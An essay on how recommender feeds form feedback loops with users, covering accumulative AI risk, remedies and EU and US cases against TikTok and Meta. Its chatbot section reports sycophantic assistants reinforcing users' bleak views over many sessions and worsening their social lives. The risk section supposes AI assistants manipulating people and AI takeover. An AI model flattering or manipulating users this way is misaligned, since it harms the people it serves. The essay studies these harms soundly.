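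The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave the platform while others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave. Users who wanted a platform switched off most often said they stayed for fear of missing out, which was the main reason for 76 percent of those on Instagram and 40 percent of those on TikTok.

This makes Zuckerberg's defence of time spent as a proxy for value look much weaker. An A/B test can detect the value in the first row of the table but not the loss in the third, because everyone else keeps using the app during the test.

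The exact amounts are less certain. Sixty percent of TikTok users put a negative value on having it on campus, yet only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without it. Some may have wanted a month without TikTok rather than its permanent end. All the participants were adults at college, where social life is unusually concentrated, and Bursztyn and colleagues expect the amounts to differ in other groups.

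The trap is itself a feedback loop, because each student who joins makes staying away a little lonelier, which pushes others to join. Moderators can't stop this loop, but it doesn't need ranking either, so it could have operated on Facebook in 2004, before the site had a ranked feed.

### Could small harms add up to a collapse?

None of these measured harms comes close to a catastrophe. The argument that recommender systems might contribute to one depends on harms combining. An existential risk is usually defined as a risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. With AI, people tend to imagine a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive path and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until it can't survive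 a shock it once could have.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040. Fakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has worn away trust, and automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that nobody trusts can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Recommender systems play only a minor part, as one of the places where AI assistants continually tailor their manipulation to each person.

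In a simple model, constant new damage leads to collapse only if damage also hampers repair. Suppose a society suffers 0.9 points of new damage every year and repairs a fifth of all outstanding damage. The total settles at 4.5 points. Now suppose each outstanding point also lowers the repair rate by one percentage point. With 0.9 points of new damage a year, the total settles at 6.8, but with 1.1 points it keeps growing. Even at 0.9, a single shock that pushes the total above 13.2 points makes it keep growing.

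The accumulative path is therefore coherent, but it depends on damage weakening a society's ability to repair itself. Kasirzadeh assumes this effect but does not estimate its strength, and acknowledges that researchers still have to build dynamic models of these feedbacks and test those models against historical data.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that such a shock would be irreversible.

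### Chatbots that remember

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (October 2026) apply the lessons of social media to chatbots. They argue that safety checks focus on vivid catastrophes and single bad outputs, and so miss harm that builds up over long use. They call this "trajectory neglect". In their example, someone keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the assistant may keep confirming the same bleak view.

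They also suggest that chatbots may tighten the feedback loop. A feed can only choose among existing items, while a chatbot can write a new reply for each user. It learns from what people tell it about their fears and relationships, which can reveal more than clicks do. If it has memory, it can carry an assumption from one session to the next. Because people use the same assistant for work, shopping and emotional support, what it learns in one area can affect its advice in another.

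Li and colleagues present this tightening as a hypothesis about design rather than a measured difference. The same features could also help users escape a loop. Ana's sister might have to skip dozens of mountain-biking clips to change her feed, but she could tell a chatbot in one sentence that it had misunderstood her.

The trials of long-term use that they cite are short and have mixed results. In a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks of talking to a sycophantic chatbot, one that agrees with users too readily, affected how people sought advice and made them less satisfied with real-world social contact. Fang and colleagues assigned people to different types of chatbot and conversation for four weeks and found no significant effects of those differences. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, though this may be because people who were already struggling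 used it more. Another study found that AI companions made people feel less lonely for a while.

Ibrahim's result suggests that a chatbot's manner can affect people's lives outside the conversation within weeks. It doesn't establish a tighter loop, in which the effect would grow as the chatbot learns about the user. Li and colleagues say no study they cite establishes a complete loop, and they don't claim accumulative harms are as severe as existential ones.

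### A dispute over priorities

People who try to reduce large-scale risks have debated for years whether recommender systems deserve their attention. Vendrov and Nixon argued in an Effective Altruism Forum essay that aligning recommenders with what users really value is among the best causes to work on.

They estimate the direct harm in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, each equal to one year of life in full health. They put the time spent on platforms such as Facebook and YouTube at 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million years of human life every year. If better recommendations would improve that time by 1 percent, the world loses 1 million QALYs a year. The 1 percent is an assumption, and they say the total could easily be off by a factor of a hundred in either direction. Vendrov expresses "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything" about the wider comparison of causes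 that follows the estimate.

On those numbers, the direct harm is much smaller than the risks Vendrov and Nixon most want to reduce. They borrow an estimate that puts the problem of aligning artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) at 3 billion QALYs a year, 3,000 times as much. They therefore argue mainly that recommenders are a good place to practise. Engineers who work on them have to infer what people want from imperfect feedback and withstand constant attempts at manipulation, and they can test their ideas on millions of users. Vendrov and Nixon guess that solving the problem for recommenders would solve 1 to 10 percent of the larger problem.

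The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the essay offered little evidence that recommender systems cause a major problem. He argued that without a clear problem to fix, nobody can be confident that a change will do more good than harm. In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note accepting that the evidence of specific harms was "quite weak and speculative", but said that their main argument didn't strongly depend on it. That is fair for the practice argument, but the figure of 1 million QALYs does depend on that evidence.

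Later research only partly answers Shah. The college study and the deactivation trials suggest that platforms do some harm, but they compare having a platform with not having one. To estimate what better recommendations would achieve, researchers would have to compare two recommenders and measure people's lives rather than their clicks. *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* (Matias and Wright, 2022) gives a real example of the backfiring changes that Shah worried about. After Instagram restricted searches for material that promoted self-harm and eating disorders in 2012, the paper reports, promoters of that material adapted and became more popular.

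### From measured harm to catastrophe

To get from the harms that researchers have measured to an existential catastrophe, all of the following would have to be true:

1. Recommender systems, and not only the apps and friendships around them, do substantial damage to whole populations.
2. The damage lasts or grows over many years, instead of levelling off as people adapt.
3. It makes people less able to act together, for instance to accept an election result or to follow health advice in an epidemic.
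4. Institutions lose the ability to repair the damage.
5. This happens in many countries at once, and a severe shock arrives before they recover.
6. The resulting collapse is permanent.

The college study gives some support to the second step, since the effect kept growing throughout the period the data covered. It gives little support to the first, because the site it studied had no recommender. The third step needs evidence about trust and cooperation, which studies of mood can't provide. A society with more depression is worse off, but it can still hold elections and run its power grid. There are scenarios and analogies for the last three steps but no measurements, so someone can accept that feeds harm millions of people and still think an existential catastrophe very unlikely.

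A smaller catastrophe, such as mass violence in one country, takes fewer steps than a worldwide or permanent decline, and the damage need not build up over decades. Such violence can happen where people already fear one another, rumours spread quickly and the police don't intervene. The persecution of the Rohingya in Myanmar, which researchers have linked to social media, was catastrophic for its victims whether or not it threatened anyone else.

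## What can be done to a loop that cannot be done to an item?

A moderator can remove a post or leave it up, but neither decision changes how the feed responds to its users. Engineers can alter this feedback loop by changing what the company counts as success, which reactions the feed learns from, how it ranks posts and how easily posts spread. These changes also affect posts that no moderator would remove, such as mountain-biking videos.

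### The breaker loop

Lubin and Gilbert want companies to add a second loop, which they call a "breaker". A company would measure the health of its users as a population alongside their engagement, and would limit its pursuit of engagement when the health measure got worse.

Engineers would treat this as constrained optimisation. Suppose a company can set how strongly its feed responds to users' interests, from 0 to 10, and call this setting *a*. The company wants the most engagement, E, that keeps measured harm, H, at or below a limit, L. A standard method is to put a price on harm, so that the company chooses *a* to maximise

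E − λ × H

After each measurement, the company updates the penalty weight, λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (H − L), but never below zero

The weight rises while harm exceeds the limit and falls when harm drops below it. The step size, η, controls how fast the weight changes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that engagement is 20a − a² and that 10 + a percent of teenage users have symptoms of depression. The limit is 16 percent and η is 1. The company's best setting is then a = 10 − λ/2.

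| | λ | *a* | Engagement | Teenagers with symptoms | Over the limit by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0 | 10 | 100 | 20% | 4 points |
| Second quarter | 4 | 8 | 96 | 18% | 2 points |
| Where it settles | 8 | 6 | 84 | 16% | 0 |

In the first quarter, harm is four points over the limit, so the weight rises from 0 to 4. In the second, harm is still two points over, so the weight rises to 6. It then keeps rising in smaller steps until it reaches 8.

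Reducing symptoms by two points lowers engagement by 4 units, and reducing them by another two points lowers it by a further 12. Engagement changes little near its peak, so a company that has tuned its feed to maximize engagement can reduce symptoms slightly without losing much of it. The company has more reason to resist a large reduction.

The breaker is itself a feedback loop, and it can be unstable. If η were 4, the weight would jump to 16 after the first quarter, fall back to 0 after the second, and keep alternating between the two, while *a* swung between 10 and 2. These swings are harder to avoid when harms appear slowly. If teenagers' moods reflected the previous quarter's feed, the weight would overshoot to 10 before settling, even with η at 1.

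### What should the breaker measure?

Lubin and Gilbert set three tests for a metric. It must be *actionable*, so that product teams can use it when they decide on changes, not only in a later audit. It must be *critical*, which means it measures a specific outcome, for a defined group, that is serious enough to justify binding limits. It must also be *comparable*, which means it is simple and standard enough to use across features and products. Time spent is actionable and comparable, but it isn't critical, because spending ten more minutes in an app is not in itself an injury.

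For mental health, they suggest established questionnaires, the shortest of which screens for depression with two questions. For trust, they suggest asking whether "most people can be trusted", as pollsters have done for years. They want separate results for groups such as teenagers, because an overall average can hide serious harm to a few.

The first test is hard to meet when each change does too little harm to detect, as with the video app's 200 changes. Lubin and Gilbert therefore expect most assessments to cover all the changes a team or company makes over a longer period, such as a quarter.

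They would make companies build the metrics into their products but not let companies choose them. They prefer to have a body of experts choose, and say the criteria must reflect the will of the people affected. They also see a case for a government agency that sets targets and carries out inspections. Companies could start voluntarily, but many employees who worked on such projects have since left, not always by choice.

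Experts can judge whether a questionnaire detects depression, but setting the highest acceptable rate at 16 percent rather than 17 is a moral and political decision. A fixed limit would also penalise a platform when a recession raised depression among its users. Comparing users with a holdout group would avoid this, but it would hide some of the harm because the platform's effects on users would spread to the holdout group.

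Lubin and Gilbert propose the breaker without testing it, so their work doesn't show how companies would adapt to it. One danger is that a company could improve the average mood it measures without making anyone feel better, because unhappy teenagers leave the app or stop answering surveys. An outside body that also surveyed people who had left would be harder to fool.

### Learning from what people say they want

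A less drastic change is to alter the signals that the feed learns from. A platform can ask some users whether they want more videos like the one they have just seen, train a model to predict everyone's answers, and add the prediction to the ranking score:

new score = engagement score + w × probability that the viewer wants more like it

In the earlier example, the quarrel scored 1.15, the sleeping cat 1.05 and the tyre repair 1.00. Suppose the model predicts a 20 percent chance that Ana would ask for more quarrels, 50 percent for cats and 80 percent for repairs. With w at 0.5, the scores become 1.25, 1.30 and 1.40. This reverses the order, so a video that Ana watches to the end in irritation no longer outranks those she would be more likely to ask for.

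YouTube has long used signals from user surveys, according to *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024). This shows that surveys are practical, but not that they prevent harm. Creators can adapt by asking viewers to tell the app they want more, as they already ask for likes. Surveys also can't undo a change in what people want. By the time Ana's sister is watching thirty clips a day, she may sincerely say that she wants them. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues also found that ranking by people's stated preferences can make a feed less angry partly by removing posts from the other political side.

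### Instructions and resets

Users can also give instructions directly. In October 2026, Facebook introduced a chatbot prompt through which they can add or remove interests, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*. Meta says that recommendations can change within the same session, and that it combines the instructions with its existing signals, according to Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*

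Christoph Trattner, who studies news recommenders, gives the example of someone who reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep recommending articles about the illness. The reader can now ask it to stop. But if she later opens one related article, a system that treats her request as just another signal may start recommending articles about the illness again.

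Instagram also lets users reset their recommendations, which it then personalises again from their new behaviour. In the gain model, a reset works like the sister's break from the app, because it leaves the gain at 0.9 and her interest climbs back. A lasting instruction to show her half as many mountain-biking clips for the same level of interest would lower the gain to 0.45. Her interest would then settle at 1.8 units, and she would see fewer than three clips a day.

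The difference between a reset and an instruction therefore depends on whether the instruction lasts. Trattner wants an explicit pause or removal to last for a stated period unless the user changes it. He suggests testing whether excluded topics return early and whether "show less" reduces how often a topic appears, but he cautions that passing these tests would not show that the controls improve anyone's mental health. The Facebook controls are too new for anyone to know their long-term effects.

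Many people struggle to describe the feed they want. Someone who asks for light-hearted humour, for example, may not think to say how much sarcasm is welcome. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe custom feeds for the social network Bluesky. A language model then interviewed some participants about such details, while others revised their descriptions alone with similar written guidance. Of those interviewed, 48 percent preferred the feed built from the interview, 29 percent preferred their original one, and the rest were neutral. Revising alone brought no significant improvement. Participants were judging posts, so the results don't show whether they would still be satisfied, or better off, after months with the feed.

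Users' satisfaction with a control can also be a misleading sign of whether it works. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, cite evidence that users can be pleased with controls that have no effect and may fail to notice large effects from controls that work. They also ask whether a platform should refuse a request for dieting videos from someone who appears to have an eating disorder. A control that follows that person's instructions could strengthen the loop. Controls also don't benefit people who never open the settings.

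### Moving hostile political posts down

Changes to the ranking reach all users, including those who never use the controls. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested one such change on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They used a browser extension, so they did not need the company's help.

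An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), describes how the extension intercepted each participant's feed and a language model checked the political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. Such posts made up about 11 percent of what participants normally saw.

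In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In another, it inserted extra hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics. The ten-day study was completed by 1,256 people, with the first three days as a baseline. The table compares each treated group with its own control group.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
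| Warmth towards the other party, after the study (0 to 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| 95 percent interval for that effect | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger while scrolling (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Both effects on warmth are statistically significant, though the true effects could be close to zero. Piccardi and colleagues equate their size with about three years of change in American partisan feeling. The final survey took place the day after the study ended, so it can't show how long the effects on warmth last. The changes in anger and sadness no longer showed up in that survey.

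Piccardi and colleagues contrast two ways feeds might polarize people, through a self-reinforcing cycle of engagement or through exposure to posts that are themselves polarizing. Their experiment tested the second explanation, which places the harm in content rather than in loops, and the results support it. Many of the posts would presumably pass a moderator's review, so the experiment also supports the claim that moderation leaves some harm in place. But this remedy closely resembles moderation, because the language model had to judge what each post expressed.

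Accounts differ on whether less hostile feeds reduce engagement. The 2024 version found no significant change in time spent on X or in the rates at which people liked and reshared posts. Coverage of the published version reports a small reduction. People with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged slightly more often with the posts they did see.

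The experiment altered feeds for only seven days, so users had little time to adapt and creators had no reason to. If X adopted the ranking for everyone, creators would look for ways around it. The language model scored only a post's text, so it could miss an insult inside a picture. One of the eight attitudes is "biased evaluation of politicized facts", and a platform's owner could stretch that category to cover opponents' arguments.

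Rankers of this kind also have to recognise new forms of harm. In *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*, Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025) had language models compare items in pairs and move the more harmful ones down, without training them on a large set of labelled examples. This worked better than two standard moderation tools. But they tested it on sequences of 20 items assembled from existing datasets, so there were no users to react to the re-ranking or creators to try to evade it.

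### Rewarding agreement across divided groups

A platform can promote posts that appeal to people who usually disagree with each other, instead of demoting hostile posts. Researchers call this bridging. For example, of two posts about a new bicycle lane, an attack on drivers might please 60 percent of cyclists and 4 percent of drivers, while a proposal for a safer junction might please 30 percent of each group. Ranking by average approval puts the attack first, at 32 percent against 30. Multiplying the two approval rates puts the proposal first, at 0.09 against 0.024.

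X and the discussion tool Polis have used bridging with varying success, according to *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect*. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of bridging and related ideas, a field experiment in which 9,386 Americans installed a browser extension that altered their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and compared five rankers with the platforms' own. Three of the five came from a competition among researchers.

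| Ranker | What it did | Effect on affective polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | Not significant |
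| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources with varied politics | −0.044 |
| All five together | | −0.027 |

The combined effect is tiny. It includes a 1.5-point fall, on a 100-point scale, in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. Stray and colleagues say this would reverse about two and a half years of the gap's average growth in the United States. Part of the fall came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, so it isn't directly comparable to the 2.1-point gain in warmth towards the other party in Piccardi's experiment.

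Diverse Approval, the ranker that most directly rewarded agreement between the parties, had no clear effect on polarization. The experiment was too small to distinguish the five rankers reliably, so Diverse Approval may not have been worse than the others. Still, the evidence for rewarding cross-party approval is weaker than the headline result suggests.

Participants' trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. This is the most direct experimental evidence so far that a change in ranking can affect social trust. The experiment needs repeating, because the researchers had registered trust as a secondary outcome and measured many other outcomes. They found no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

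Engagement fell slightly overall, but the change differed between platforms. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, a total drop of about 15 seconds a day. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms have not always found the best available balance between profit and public benefit. Because all three feeds changed together, some participants may instead have moved their time from Facebook and Reddit to X.

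People also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, perhaps because news can be depressing or because the new posts displaced ones that people valued. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarization without significantly worsening people's experiences, so it looks the most promising of the five.

### What happens when creators adapt?

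By the final survey in January 2025, participants had used the new rankers for roughly three to four months. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, so the results probably include most of that adjustment. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, but the researchers found no sign that dropouts had skewed the comparison.

As in the Meta trials, creators had no reason to adapt. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that a platform-wide change would have larger effects because journalists and politicians would write for the new ranking, less polarized users would share less polarizing posts, and the change would reach phones, which the extension could not. This is plausible, since participants in the experiments by Brady and colleagues learned to post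 whatever earned likes.

Creators might also learn to imitate the qualities that a ranker rewards. Stray and colleagues planned to reward nuance but dropped their nuance classifier because it mostly responded to comment length. If a platform had used it, writers could have ranked higher by padding their posts. A small minority may also describe real mistreatment in posts that the majority finds unwelcome, and a ranker that rewards agreement by requiring approval from both groups would bury those posts.

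Members of the team are now building recommender software for Bluesky and related apps, where users could choose such feeds. That would allow much longer tests. However, creators will respond only if enough people choose the feeds to affect creators' audiences, and the people who choose these feeds may be the least hostile to begin with.

### Slowing the spread

Friction means making an action slightly harder, for example by asking people to confirm that they want to share a post, or by limiting how many people they can forward it to. It weakens the loop in which users pass posts to one another, without anyone having to judge what the posts say.

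In the gain model, a small cut in gain reduces a post's reach much more when the gain is high, so the same friction hardly affects an ordinary post but can halve the reach of a highly contagious one. This helps when false rumours spread fastest, but friction slows an equally contagious flood warning just as much.

The 2020 trial that removed reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds found no effect on polarization. But it did not test friction's main effect, because everyone else on Facebook could still reshare posts, so the chains of sharing remained intact.

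Facebook came closer to testing those chains when it weakened its ranking boost for posts likely to be reshared. In early tests, this change reduced the spread of false content.

People can get around friction added to sharing by copying text, posting screenshots or using several accounts. They may also get used to a confirmation prompt and tap through it without reading it. A convincing trial would slow sharing across whole communities and last long enough for users to get used to the prompts and for publishers to look for ways around them.

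## Can law act on the loop without judging the content?

A company that voluntarily weakens a feedback loop can strengthen it again as soon as engagement falls. Lawmakers can take that choice away, but a government that decides which lawful videos people see is acting as a censor. Regulating the loop seems to avoid this problem, because the rules would cover how a feed responds to people and not which videos it can show. In 2026 the European Commission (the EU's executive) and lawyers in Los Angeles both built cases about the loop, but had trouble keeping the content of the videos out of the argument.

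### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) shields online services from liability for what their users post, on certain conditions. It also gives the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, duties that concern their systems. The Commission designated TikTok as one of these platforms in April 2023, according to *TikTok under the DSA* (2026), an analysis from the University of Luxembourg.

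Article 34 requires these platforms to assess their systemic risks every year. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, list the four categories:

- illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- risks to civic debate, elections and public security
- risks to public health and to minors, including their physical and mental wellbeing

A platform can therefore create a systemic risk without hosting anything illegal. The article also requires companies to consider whether and how the design of their recommender systems influences each risk (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

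Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks a company has identified. These can include changes to the recommender system or default settings as well as to moderation.

Like Lubin and Gilbert's breaker, the two articles make a company watch for harm to a population and respond to it. But a breaker needs an agreed measure of harm and a limit, and under the DSA each company largely rates its own risks. Chapman and Steinberg found that in the first two years, companies' assessments focused on content and users' behaviour, and lacked the figures to tell whether any remedy worked.

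### The February findings on addictive design

In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the Digital Services Act. The features it named were infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), constant new videos feed the urge to keep scrolling and put people into "autopilot mode". The Commission also said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

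TikTok does collect such data. Chapman and Steinberg cite internal studies, disclosed in American lawsuits, in which 19 percent of users aged 13 to 15 were active between midnight and 5 a.m.

The Commission doubted that TikTok's existing remedies worked, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parental controls take time and skill to set up. The Commission wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, adapt the recommender, and introduce effective breaks, including at night. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

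Most of this case doesn't depend on what the videos are about. For example, a child who stays up until three in the morning watching cat videos loses as much sleep as one who stays up just as late watching sad videos.

Infinite scroll and autoplay can strengthen a loop even though they don't choose any videos. Suppose Ana's sister uses an app without them and has a gain of 0.45, so her interest in mountain biking settles at 1.8 units. The company then adds both features, and she watches for twice as long. If the mix of videos stays the same, she sees twice as many mountain-biking clips for each unit of interest. Her gain doubles to 0.9, and her interest climbs to ten units. A rule against infinite scroll could reverse that without anyone examining the clips.

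### The November findings on rabbit holes

The Commission's second case concerns the recommender itself. On 6 November 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor adequately reduced the "rabbit hole effect" of its For You feed. The more someone interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, this can damage mental health when the videos concern themes such as sadness, isolation or body image.

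*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials said the EU's case against TikTok was not about removing content. Investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day". Psychiatrists, psychologists and system design specialists helped them analyse about 20,000 videos. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommendations, and that they knew of no similar enforcement action elsewhere.

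This is very close to Lubin and Gilbert's argument, but outsiders can't yet judge the evidence for it. The Commission is keeping its specific testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. In its public summary, the Commission says that rabbit holes *can* harm people, but it doesn't estimate how many users enter one or how much worse they feel afterwards.

The Commission also found that users have trouble escaping the loop. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, as the gain model predicts, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while.

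In a lawsuit unsealed in October 2026, New York's attorney general alleges that TikTok gave thousands of users, including children, versions of the American refresh tool that did nothing (Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). No court has ruled on the claim.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, make its controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. It also wants the company to stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). That would be a large change for an app whose design lets it measure viewing time precisely. Dropping the signal would help most with videos that people watch without wanting more of them. It would do less for a teenager who likes every dieting video she sees, because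 her likes would still count.

TikTok replied that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented the platform's architecture and commitment to safety. It said it gives users "direct and intuitive control".

Neither set of findings is final. TikTok can inspect the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators before it decides. The largest possible fine is 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker notes that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. The case could also end without a fine. In December 2025 the Commission closed another part of its TikTok proceedings, on advertising transparency, by accepting binding commitments.

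### What TikTok says about repetition

TikTok accepts part of the Commission's reasoning. Its 2025 risk report has a category called "Concentrated Content", which Isola describes in detail. Under it, TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm their wellbeing even when the videos comply with its rules.

Its main remedy is a set of *dispersion models*, which avoid recommending a series of similar videos on certain permitted themes, such as borderline extreme dieting and fitness, or personal stories about mental health. To do this, the software has to recognise a video's theme, check how many similar videos the viewer has recently seen, and choose something else if there are too many.

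TikTok doesn't say how many videos on the same theme are too many, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". For someone who watches 500 videos a day, a rule against showing two in a row on the same theme would still allow 250 on that theme, while a limit of one in ten would allow 50.

A daily limit would act on the loop more directly. In the gain model, a maximum of ten mountain-biking clips a day would hold the sister's interest at four units instead of ten, because growing interest would no longer bring her more clips.

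TikTok also gives little evidence that dispersion works. It rates the risk from online engagement as medium-high before its remedies and medium after them, basing the lower rating partly on removals. Between July 2024 and March 2025, after reports from users, TikTok removed 20,766 videos under its policy on suicide and self-harm and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities and challenges. Isola objects that dispersion applies to videos that stay on the platform. We can't tell from the number of removals whether someone who has seen four permitted videos about loneliness will get a fifth.

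The objection is sound, and it applies to another of TikTok's figures. About 2.6 million users in the EU had filtered out hashtags or keywords by March 2025, but TikTok doesn't report whether they saw less of what they wanted to avoid. TikTok also gives a single rating to all its online engagement risks, which include repetition, extended use and social comparison. Even if the evidence behind that rating were good, nobody could tell from it whether dispersion had helped.

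Better evidence would come from giving dispersion to some users and withholding it from others, as TikTok has done. In 2021 it changed its algorithm to stop harmful themes from flooding feeds, but kept 10 percent of American users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports these details, which come from a confidential TikTok document that Bloomberg obtained.

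A comparison on that scale could have shown whether dispersion improves people's mental health. But according to the reporting, TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed made the app less "sticky". A regulator could require companies that run such tests to also measure wellbeing and publish the results. Companies would still have to justify withholding a protection from people who might need it.

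### The verdict in Los Angeles

American plaintiffs face an obstacle that the Commission does not. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites, including YouTube and Meta's platforms, from liability for what other people post on them. If a cyclist uses a bike shop's online forum to spread lies about a mechanic, the mechanic can sue the cyclist but generally not the shop.

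Lawyers have therefore begun to sue over the design of platforms. The plaintiff in the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley or KGM, said that social media had hooked her in childhood and made her mental health problems worse. Her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The trial judge let the case proceed because it concerned "product design and other non-speech issues".

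In March 2026, after a five-week trial, the jury found that negligence by both Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in causing her harm. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

A substantial factor need not be the only cause, or even the main one. Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". That may be true of teenagers in general, but it doesn't address what happened to Kaley. Likewise, her case can't show how much harm the companies' products do to a whole population.

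We can also learn little about feedback loops from the verdict. Infinite scroll would work the same way on a feed that didn't adapt to users' reactions, so the jury could find the design harmful without deciding whether the feed's response to Kaley made things worse.

In June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and YouTube followed within a week. YouTube had argued at trial that it is not a social media platform, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Lawyers for both companies had repeatedly objected that the evidence concerned content protected by Section 230. The appeal could therefore affect thousands of similar lawsuits as well as Kaley's.

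Meta has since settled a much larger dispute, agreeing in August to pay $17 billion to resolve claims by 47 states. The settlement ended the trial in Oakland before a jury could decide it. The proposed terms include a hard cap on children's daily use, pauses, a ban on push notifications during weekday school hours, and limits on features such as "like" counts (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Meta also promised controls on bullying and on harmful material about eating disorders and self-harm. The deal therefore regulates both design and content, and because it is a settlement, it doesn't decide whether American law can separate them.

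### A feed of drying paint

Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, thinks law can't act on the loop without judging the content. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), he asks readers to imagine an Instagram on which every post is a video of paint drying. It would have the same infinite scroll, autoplay, recommendations and notifications, but nobody would become addicted or sue. He concludes that these features matter only because of the content they deliver.

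The thought experiment refutes the extreme claim that a feed would do the same damage whatever it contained, but it doesn't show that design is harmless. Nobody would get drunk in a pub that served only water, but a landlord who keeps refilling a drunk customer's glass with whisky may still be at fault. The whisky and the refilling are both necessary for the harm. Similarly, replacing the mountain-biking clips with footage of drying paint would prevent the harm to Ana's sister, but so would showing her three of the biking clips a day instead of thirty.

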